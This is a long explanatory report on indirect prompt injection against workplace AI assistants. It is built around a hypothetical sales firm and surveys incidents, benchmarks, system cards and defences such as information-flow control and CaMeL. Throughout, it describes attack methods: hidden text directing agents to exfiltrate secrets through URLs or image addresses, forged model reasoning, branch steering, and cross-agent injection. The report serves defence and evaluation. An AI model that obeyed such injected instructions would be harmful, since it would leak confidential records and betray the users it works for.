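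The survey is decent evidence that fear of oversharing has slowed Copilot's adoption, at least among the American companies it reached. It offers little evidence about prompt injection, which CoreView's announcement doesn't mention, since an assistant can show employees files they shouldn't see without any attacker. The most useful result here may be that 63% of organisations put off or limit reviews of who can open what because they take too long, so folders that are overshared at those companies are likely to stay that way.

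### Has anyone been robbed this way?

Researchers have repeatedly used these attacks to take data out of real products under test conditions, as in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, GeminiJack, SearchLeak and ReLeak.

Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Slack said in 2024 that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Google confirmed Noma's GeminiJack findings and the fix to SecurityWeek, but the published confirmation did not cover whether anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

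Attackers are trying indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for it in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software searched for well-known injection phrases, Gemini classified each suspicious text by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide AI systems or keep them away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

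The study covers public web pages, not the company mail where a message to Nadia's assistant would arrive. Its first step would also miss an injection that reads like ordinary business correspondence, as EchoLeak's email did. So the study is good evidence that clumsy attempts are widespread, but poor evidence about skilled ones.

Other security companies report similar activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes injections that Forcepoint found on live websites, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also documents real web-based attacks. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August. The phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed in October comes closest to Calder's situation, because criminals hid text for AI assistants in emails, though not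 to make the assistants search company records.

As of early December 2026, no security agency or large provider appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker stole a company's records by injecting instructions into a workplace assistant's search.

Some incident databases label researchers' demonstrations as real harm, so anyone who counts those labels will count demonstrations as thefts. OECD's monitor, which uses AI to classify news reports, labels GeminiJack an incident with realised harm, although a note on one article on the same page says that Google fixed the flaw before any actual harm occurred. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* states that attackers' methods were "exploited in practice", but the exploits it describes were Capsule's own tests of ShareLeak and PipeLeak.

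### How much the silence is worth

Victims have little to notice in these attacks, so a lack of reports is not very reassuring. The employee gets a normal answer, no malware runs, and Paganini describes GeminiJack's traffic as looking legitimate.

Let p be the chance that someone detects a theft and makes it public. If n thefts have taken place independently, the chance that there are no reports at all is

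(1 − p)^n

If each theft has a 50% chance of being reported, five thefts would all go unreported only about 3% of the time, so an absence of reports would suggest that there had been very few. If the chance is 1%, 50 thefts would all go unreported 61% of the time, and it would take about 300 thefts to bring that down to 5%. Nobody knows the real chance, but for an attack designed to look like normal traffic, a value near 1% is more plausible than one near 50%.

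Vendors can find attacks more easily than their customers can when they know what to look for. After a researcher reports an attack, the vendor can search its logs for similar requests, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is better evidence than the general lack of reported attacks. It still covers only the method that Microsoft knew about. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists where Google learns of new attacks: its own testers, automated testing, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. The list doesn't include attacks detected against customers, though Google may have left them out of a public post.

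The attacker's motive affects p too. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, so a wave of extortion based on these attacks would probably have come to light by now. A competitor who wanted to know Calder's offer would have good reason to keep quiet. There may also have been few thefts because older methods are easier. Google notes that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its benefits, and that injections used to be difficult and unreliable. It expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

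## How well filters and model training block injected instructions

The number of records Nadia's assistant could fetch would matter much less if the model ignored the instructions in the stranger's email. To keep models from following such instructions, developers screen text before the model reads it, and they train the model or format its context so that it treats fetched text as data. The best current models resist far more attacks than those of 2025, but the published success rates depend heavily on how the attacker in the test behaves.

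### Screening text for instructions

A text classifier scores each incoming text, and the developer chooses the score at which the software blocks it. A stricter setting catches more injections but also blocks more genuine messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of genuine messages, Nadia's assistant would lose 300 of the 30,000 in her mailbox. Aim's email got past a filter of this kind because it read like business correspondence.

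Some detectors examine more than a text's wording. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's text classifier, Prompt Shield, with two other detectors. One is an "LLM judge", a language model told to flag injections. The other, TaskTracker, compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads an email to detect whether the model has drifted from the user's task.

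The comparison was a public contest. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message without the user's permission. In two of the four settings, the assistant searched a mailbox and read the ten most relevant emails, so an attack could work only if the search retrieved the planted email. In one of these two, the attack also had to make the assistant copy a profit forecast from another email into the message. Participants knew how the defences worked, could try as often as they liked and learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

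The first round drew about 371,000 emails, and fewer than 1% succeeded from start to finish. The defences missed about 180,000 emails, but only 4% of those made the assistant send anything, compared with 19% of the 183,000 that the defences caught. Wording that got past a filter was evidently also worse at directing the model.

The 1% includes many practice attempts, so it is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. The share of teams that eventually succeeded is more useful, and the table shows it for the profit-forecast setting with GPT-4o mini. Spotlighting marks fetched text as data instead of screening it.

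| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before a team's first success, all settings | Working injections detected in a later rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield (text classifier) | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of them | 17% | – | 99.8% (without spotlighting) |

The judge did best but costs much more to run than a text classifier. In the rerun, the detectors flagged none of the legitimate emails, but the researchers had invented those emails, and real mail is messier.

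In the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o mini. This round left out the settings with a search. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The text classifier fared worse against the new emails. Its original version caught 43% of those that worked on the model, and an updated version caught 49%.

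### Marking fetched text as data

In the contest, spotlighting meant putting random delimiters around the emails, replacing the spaces in the emails with a random string and telling the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. A sender who doesn't know the delimiters can't easily fake the end of the marked text, but the method can make text harder for a model to use. Almost no attacks worked on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model when it had to read many spotlighted emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could no longer process them properly.

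Developers also train models to rank instructions by the role of the text they appear in, a ranking called an instruction hierarchy. Each stretch of text in the model's context has a role label, such as "user", "tool" (which covers fetched text) or the model's own reasoning. Training on conflicting instructions teaches the model to follow the user and treat tool text as information.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models keep track of the role labels. They put the same passages of web text under different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only from differences the label caused.

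They then took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and labelled it as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being tool text. The models represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text from a user, even when it is labelled as tool output.

Ye and colleagues next tested whether this confusion predicts when an agent will obey a hidden command. They gave an agent web pages to summarise and hid in them a command to send out a private file. They placed the same command in 212 framings, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text.

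Injections that imitated the model's own reasoning also worked. Ordinary injections succeeded against most of the agents tested in 0 to 2% of attempts, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%. In a separate chat test, rewriting the forged reasoning in a different style without changing its argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

A model can resist an injection by identifying where the text came from or by matching it to attacks seen in training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on matching, which would explain why new wording keeps getting through. Their evidence is good for the four models they probed, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some framings may also have been more persuasive than others, but the link with obedience held when the researchers accounted for the role stated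 in each framing. Larger and newer models may have learned to distinguish sources, which the same kind of probe could test.

### One attack on 28 models

A company's resistance to injected instructions depends greatly on which model it chooses. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a web-search tool and an internal knowledge base containing a secret about a project. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, where hidden white text on a white background told it to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server as part of a web address. The model's own training was the agent's only protection.

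Each of the 28 models faced 1,068 variants of the attack, with one run per variant. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of runs, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model in 28.3%, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout in 14.8%. More than half of the models leaked it in under 2% of runs. Six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, had a leak rate of 0.0%.

Model size explained little of the difference in leak rates. An 8-billion-parameter Gemini model leaked the secret in 0.3% of runs, while the 402-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick leaked it in 10.1%. Rall and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training, such as OpenAI's use of an instruction hierarchy, but they compared finished products and couldn't isolate the cause.

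The attacks were also crude, and several of the most successful templates had been public since 2023. A score of 0.0% therefore shows that a model resists well-known attacks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b leaked the secret in only 1.0% of these runs. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, however, an ordinary injection succeeded against it 26% of the time, and forged reasoning succeeded at least 56% of the time. The tasks differed, but a company that had seen only the first result would have trusted the model far too much.

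### Three layers around a document chatbot

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested three layers of defence on a customer-support chatbot that searched 500 documents. The first layer screens the user's question. The second scans the retrieved passages, labels each part of the context by source and tells the model which sources outrank others. The third checks the answer for signs that an attack has worked.

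Without any defence, an average of 71.4% of attacks succeeded across three models. Each of the three layers of defence, used alone, reduced this to 44.2%, 51.8% and 38.6%, and all three together reduced it to 11.3%. The layers complemented one another well, since about 17% of attacks would have succeeded if each layer had stopped the same share regardless of what the others caught.

Ahmed and colleagues examined 32 attacks that still succeeded. Twelve used wording unlike anything the first layer had learned, and eight were mild suggestions in retrieved documents, with no explicit command for the scanner to find. Seven changed the answer too little to trigger the final check, and five spread the attack over several turns of conversation.

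The false-positive rate is harder to believe. The full system reportedly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions, but the first layer alone affected 5.1%, and adding layers can't release a question that the first has stopped. Pairs of layers affected between 5.8% and 7.4%, so the full system's true rate is probably nearer 7%. At that rate, it would interfere with about 17 of the roughly 240 questions Calder's salespeople ask each day.

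The results also apply less to company data than the study's term "exfiltration" suggests, because the scoring checked for leaks of the chatbot's own instructions. Most of the test attacks came from the user rather than from a document. All three models are old, and the attacker didn't know about the defences or adapt to them.

### Resistance figures from September 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan collected injections from public competitions and kept about 1,800 that, according to Anthropic, transferred well between models. These injections target agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen.

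Each attempt runs one stored attack against one scenario. The figure for 15 attempts is the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

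Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble Nadia's assistant, the attack success rate was 0.0% even within 15 attempts.

Comparisons between companies need care because the test conditions differed. Anthropic turned off its protections against injection but left on its general misuse filters, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The Gemini figure comes from Anthropic's card. According to VentureBeat, Google's own card for Gemini 3 reported a relative improvement but no absolute rates. The fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is easier to interpret because OpenAI reports both figures.

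OpenAI's internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model the company trained to find injections, and counts each attack query separately. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol's rates are not the chance of a breach in real use, and the same applies to Astra's. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the test doesn't measure how Astra would fare against a very different attacker.

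Anthropic's browser test used an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques across 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic measures the percentage of attacks that succeed. The percentage of environments in which at least one attempt succeeds would usually be higher, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* calls that measure the harder standard.

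These browser tests also show how much protection filters add beyond a model's training. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's current safeguards inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In its coding tool, a separate classifier also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past two checks with different inputs.

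### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed test consists of existing attacks. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, and they have an incentive to keep going until the score improves. Attackers drop whatever the model resists, keep whatever works, and look for wording that nobody has tested. The test score doesn't measure how well the model resists that new wording.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attack emails from the contest on models that nobody had attacked in it. The emails succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, compared with less than 5% for attacks on earlier benchmarks. Against GPT-5, the success rate was 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. A person attacking GPT-5 directly might do better, since these emails were written to attack other models.

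Gray Swan adds new attacks to its benchmark for this reason. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Anthropic also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

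Models that contestants attack directly tend to score worse on a benchmark built from those attacks, because many of the attacks are tailored to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but a company that deploys an assistant has to expect attacks designed for the model it uses.

### One success in 500 messages

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a 1% success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Even a low success rate can leave a high risk when an attacker sends many messages. If each message independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used for repeated chances of retrieval. For 500 messages, that is about 99% if p is 1%, and about 39% if p is 0.1%,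 Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

An average success rate can hide large differences between situations. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one assistant in ten and never on the others. The average is 1%, but sending 500 messages to each assistant would succeed against only about 10% of them, rather than the 99% expected if every assistant had a 1% rate. Such differences always lower the share of assistants compromised, because many attempts go to assistants on which the attack can't work. Sending the same text 500 times also adds little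 if the model reacts to it similarly each time.

An attacker can also raise p by learning from each failure, as the teams in Microsoft's contest did. If 500 companies use the same model, a text that works at one will probably work at many others.

The 99% is also too high for Calder because the 1% applies only to messages the model reads, and most of 500 emails in Nadia's mailbox might never come up in a search. The formula is best used as a warning that a low rate per message doesn't guarantee a low rate per company.

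### What a lower rate gains

Defenders can argue that an attacker who needs 500 attempts is much worse off than one who needs five, partly because each failure gives the company a chance to notice. In the contest, teams made nearly six times as many attempts before their first success against the LLM judge as against the text classifier.

Suppose each attempt has a probability s of succeeding and a probability c of getting the attacker caught and shut out. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

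s / (s + c)

If half of all attempts get the attacker caught (c = 50%), the attacker succeeds before being caught about 17% of the time when the success rate per attempt (s) is 10%, 2% when s is 1%, and 0.2% when s is 0.1%. Lowering the success rate has a lasting benefit only with detection, because a patient attacker who is never caught eventually gets through.

Alerts only help if somebody acts on them. In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request, but the data still leaked. Blocking the sender achieves little if the attacker can open a new email account in a minute. An attacker can also buy the same assistant, practise on invented records and send Calder only the attack that works. Calder couldn't notice those practice runs, though the vendor might.

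Willison (2026) discusses a public test in which about 6,000 attacks on an assistant all failed. Even if those attacks were independent and typical of real ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. For Calder, such damage would include a leak of its offer for the competitor before the deal is signed.

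## System designs that limit what an injected message can reach

One of the stranger's emails may eventually get past the model, so Calder also needs limits that hold even when the model follows an injected instruction. Ordinary software around the model can enforce them, and no wording in an email can change that software's rules. But Nadia's job consists largely of combining what customers write with what the firm knows, so any limit strict enough to stop an attacker will block some of that work.

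### Three things to keep apart

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily get an assistant with all three to send private data out. Removing any one of them prevents this, because the attacker then has no way in, nothing to steal or no way to get the data out. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, but Nadia's assistant has all three by design.

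Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's rule is therefore more permissive than Willison's advice about the full combination, but it also covers changes that send no data out. If the stranger's email makes Nadia's assistant halve a customer's prices in the CRM, Meta's rule applies even though Willison's warning doesn't, because no data leaves Calder.

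In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labeled as safe the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things. That combination can do harm even without private data. For example, if an assistant reads strangers' messages and can post on the company's website, a message could make it publish a scam. Meta has since changed the diagram and describes the rule as a minimum.

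Meta describes options for an email assistant, each of which would limit Nadia in a different way. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, it can't help with new customers. If it has no access to private data, it can't look up a customer's contract. If it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, it can still do most of what she needs. Calder would also have to stop outside images from loading in answers.

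The rule is crude, though, because it treats a price list the same as the memo on Calder's offer. A finer rule requires software that tracks where each piece of text came from and who may see it.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would mix the labeled data in forbidden ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that uses this method.

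1. When a search returns text, the software labels it. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another lists the people who may read the text.
2. The software carries the labels through the run. It can't tell which passages influenced the model, so it gives everything the model writes the combined labels of everything in the context. One untrusted passage makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every passage may read the result.
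3. Before each action, the software compares the labels with the rule for that action. An action with consequences, such as changing a record, requires a context free of untrusted text. The rule for sending data is

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

All of Calder's staff may read the memo on the offer, but only Nadia and the stranger may read the stranger's email. Text based on both is untrusted because the email is, and only Nadia may read it because only she may read both sources. The assistant can show her the text but can't send it to the stranger, whatever the model outputs. The author-based permission rule would have kept the memo out of the context, but this rule can let it in and still keep its contents from the stranger.

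*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for sending, under which an agent may send data to someone outside the list of readers if it decided to do so before reading anything untrusted. If Nadia asks the assistant to email the hospital the end date of its contract, the email can go out because the decision came from her, even though the hospital can't open the contract file.

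A weakness of labels is that reading one email makes the rest of the run untrusted. FIDES avoids this where it can by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model that plans the work only the variable's name.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of the three latest emails. The assistant fetches the emails into one variable. An isolated model with no tools reads them and writes the summary into another variable, which the assistant then sends. A malicious email can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or start another search. The planning model can open a variable when it needs to see the text, but the system then treats the rest of the run as untrusted.

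### The stranger's email under these rules

Suppose Calder adopts such a system, and the stranger's email contains instructions like GeminiJack's.

1. Nadia asks which cold rooms would suit a small hotel. The search returns four product documents and the stranger's email.
2. The software labels the email untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model sees the four documents and the variable's name. If it can answer from the documents, the attack ends here.
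3. Suppose the model opens the email anyway, to see what dimensions the hotel gave. The whole run becomes untrusted. The model obeys the hidden instructions and requests a search for "acquisition".
4. The software checks the request before running it. If Calder's rules count a search as an action with consequences, the software refuses, and the memo never enters the context.
5. If the rules leave searches unrestricted, the assistant fetches the memo and writes the figure into an image address. The software finds that the owner of the outside server isn't among the memo's permitted readers, and it removes the image before the answer reaches Nadia's browser.

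Calder would have to set up the last two checks deliberately. Agent systems usually treat reading as harmless, so the search for "acquisition" would run by default. Costa and colleagues also treat an answer to the user as harmless by default, but note that developers can check answers too. EchoLeak's data left through an answer, so an assistant that displays images needs that check. The check also has to finish before the browser displays anything, which the defence that Varonis got around in SearchLeak did not do.

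### A plan written in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) locks in the plan before any untrusted text arrives. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. One model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program that sets out every search and action. Another model, which has no tools, reads fetched text when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value of a variable.

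For Nadia's question, the program would search for cold rooms suited to a small hotel, have the reading model recommend one and display the answer. The program never searches for "acquisition", so it doesn't retrieve the memo. The stranger's email could still cause a bad recommendation. It could also put information from the other four passages into an image address, so CaMeL needs a check on the answer as well.

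A fixed plan doesn't help much if the user asks the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user told an agent to read a file and do exactly what it said. With its security rules turned off, CaMeL wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, including the attacker's instructions. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these tests but completed far fewer tasks. The employee in Noma's ForcedLeak test similarly told the agent to answer the lead's questions.

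Attackers can also choose among the steps that a plan already allows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had to write branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice to dismiss. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, following a valid branch to the attacker's website. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

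CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs it. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent obtained a summary of job applicants based on a database that contained an injection. It included the summary in a request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

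### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The main test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with injections planted in what the agent reads. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them small. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on a version of AgentDojo for cooperating agents. Their figure for lost tasks comes from a separate set of professional tasks.

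| System and test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL with 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 2,322 of 13,935 | 20 of 13,935 | 59% | 25% |
| CaMeL with five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.2% | – | 21.6 points lower |

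The zero for FIDES depends partly on judgement. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection, for example because the rules permitted the action. The rule checks matter, since 21 attacks succeeded when FIDES hid untrusted text but enforced no rules.

CaMeL lost tasks in Xu and colleagues' test partly because many of the small models couldn't reliably write a working program. With one model, 68% of the programs failed to run. Repeated repairs also helped raise CaMeL's average use to 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times the 28,000 that an undefended agent used. CaMeL lost fewer tasks with stronger models, lowering completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

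Even without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, so the test couldn't measure what CaMeL adds to that model. Multi-CaMeL cut the 0.2% to zero across all five models but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Simpler defences can look better on the same kind of test. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks and scored 27.5% on tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that shares its name with the company that attacked Slack AI, let through 7.5% and scored 90%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for routine work, but it is a poor choice for guarding the offer for the competitor against an attacker who keeps trying.

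### Searching less

Calder can also limit what the assistant retrieves, without tracking labels through the whole run. Few studies examine defences at this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts 42 studies of attacks that mainly plant text in the collection before a search, but only four of defences that mainly protect the collection.

**Choosing sources for each task.** A question about cold rooms for hotels needs only the product files, so the software could leave out the mailbox, which contains the stranger's email. A program, or a model that has seen only Nadia's words, has to choose the sources. Some questions need several. If she asks what to offer a hospital when its contract is up for renewal, the assistant needs the hospital's emails, its contract and the price list, but not the folder about buying a competitor.

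**Keeping outside mail out of shared indexes.** Calder could put emails and web enquiries in a separate index and search it only on request, much as Reddy and Gujral proposed for Copilot. They write that Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak reportedly added options to exclude external communications in certain contexts, though Copilot might then miss relevant information. The separation is harder to maintain in the CRM, where salespeople paste customers' words into their own notes.

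**Building queries only from the user's words** would have kept the word "Heron" in the stranger's enquiry from retrieving the memo. But Nadia would have to add a subject to "draft a reply". That would take her a few seconds for a simple enquiry, but she would have to add six subjects for a customer's email with six questions.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, restricts actions in a similar way. It sends a message or payment only if the recipient, amount and other key details appear in the user's request, or the user confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. It completed 29% of tasks under attack, compared with 50% for the undefended agent. Injected text can still change which records CapLite reads and what its messages contain. If Nadia named the stranger as the recipient, the memo's figure could end up in the reply.

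**Capping the number of searches.** A cap on searches is better at preventing bulk theft than at protecting a short secret. If Calder allowed one search per request instead of five, the most text a run could fetch would fall from 75,000 characters to 15,000. An injected message also couldn't trigger a search, because Nadia's question would already have used the only one. But Nadia could no longer ask questions that need two searches, such as which hospitals have had compressor failures and when their contracts end. A cap of two would allow those questions, but it would also let an injected message trigger a search for "acquisition".

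An isolated model can read outside text, such as the hospital's email about its service contract and the engineer's visit, and return only fixed fields. Ordinary code then uses those fields to choose the search.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | The sender's verified address | The hospital |
| Subjects of the request | Chosen by the isolated model from contract date, service report, price, complaint and other | Contract date, service report |
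| Product range | Chosen by the isolated model from Calder's catalogue | None |

The code looks up the contract date and the service report in the hospital's account, and the assistant drafts an answer. The stranger has no account, so the same code would find only the standard price list. An injection could make the isolated model choose the wrong subject, but it couldn't enter "acquisition" or another customer's name unless the developer added a free-text field for search terms.

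FIDES supports a version of this method. Its labels record what form an answer can take, so its rules can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject a sentence. Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of their main tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so the results above don't show how well the method works.

Fixed fields suit requests that arrive every day. If the hospital asks whether a new compressor can run on its emergency generator, the model returns "other" and Nadia has to look up the answer herself. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this limitation. Their designs "explicitly prevent" agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Calder could use such a design for routine customer mail and let Nadia run a broader assistant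 that never reads that mail.

### When labels spread to everything

Labels accumulate in a long conversation, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose Nadia spends a morning asking about a customer's email, a colleague's shared notes and the planned purchase. By noon, the assistant's context is untrusted, and perhaps only she may read all of it. The assistant can no longer update the CRM or send a colleague a summary, even for a request unrelated to what it read that morning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, at which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

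*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far a better layout of agents can prevent sensitive labels from spreading. The simulation divided more than 9,000 abstract tasks among groups of agents and measured how many tool calls involved a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to one another instead of through intermediaries. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread too, but no layout prevented it completely. Because the simulation used no language model, it shows where labels spread but not how much real work they would block.

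Much of the spreading is unnecessary, because a model often ignores most of what it reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES against its own system, NeuroTaint, which estimates what influenced the output. In 140 scenarios where nothing carried over, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which text influenced a decision without being copied into the output, while NeuroTaint missed three. These results come from a competitor, but Costa and colleagues themselves say that FIDES doesn't stop such indirect leaks.

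According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), label creep can make agents unusable unless developers find safe rules for removing labels automatically. One such rule is to remove labels from fixed fields, such as a date or a choice from a list, because they can carry little of an attacker's text. Starting each request with a fresh context also clears the labels, but Nadia would have to repeat herself whenever she asked a follow-up question. Notes in the assistant's memory would need their own labels, or an injection could return through them.

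### Asking the user

When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much information-flow control hinders agents by leaving out this option. Those tests compared an unrestricted agent with a restricted one that had no way to request approval. Many real agents already ask before they act. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code reads without asking but by default needs approval for other actions.

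The researchers therefore counted approvals. They also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planning model the rules and has it look for a plan that follows them. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo without attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% | 48.2 |
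| Labels, but no hidden text | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels save work, because a person has to approve an action only when the software can't establish that it's safe. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

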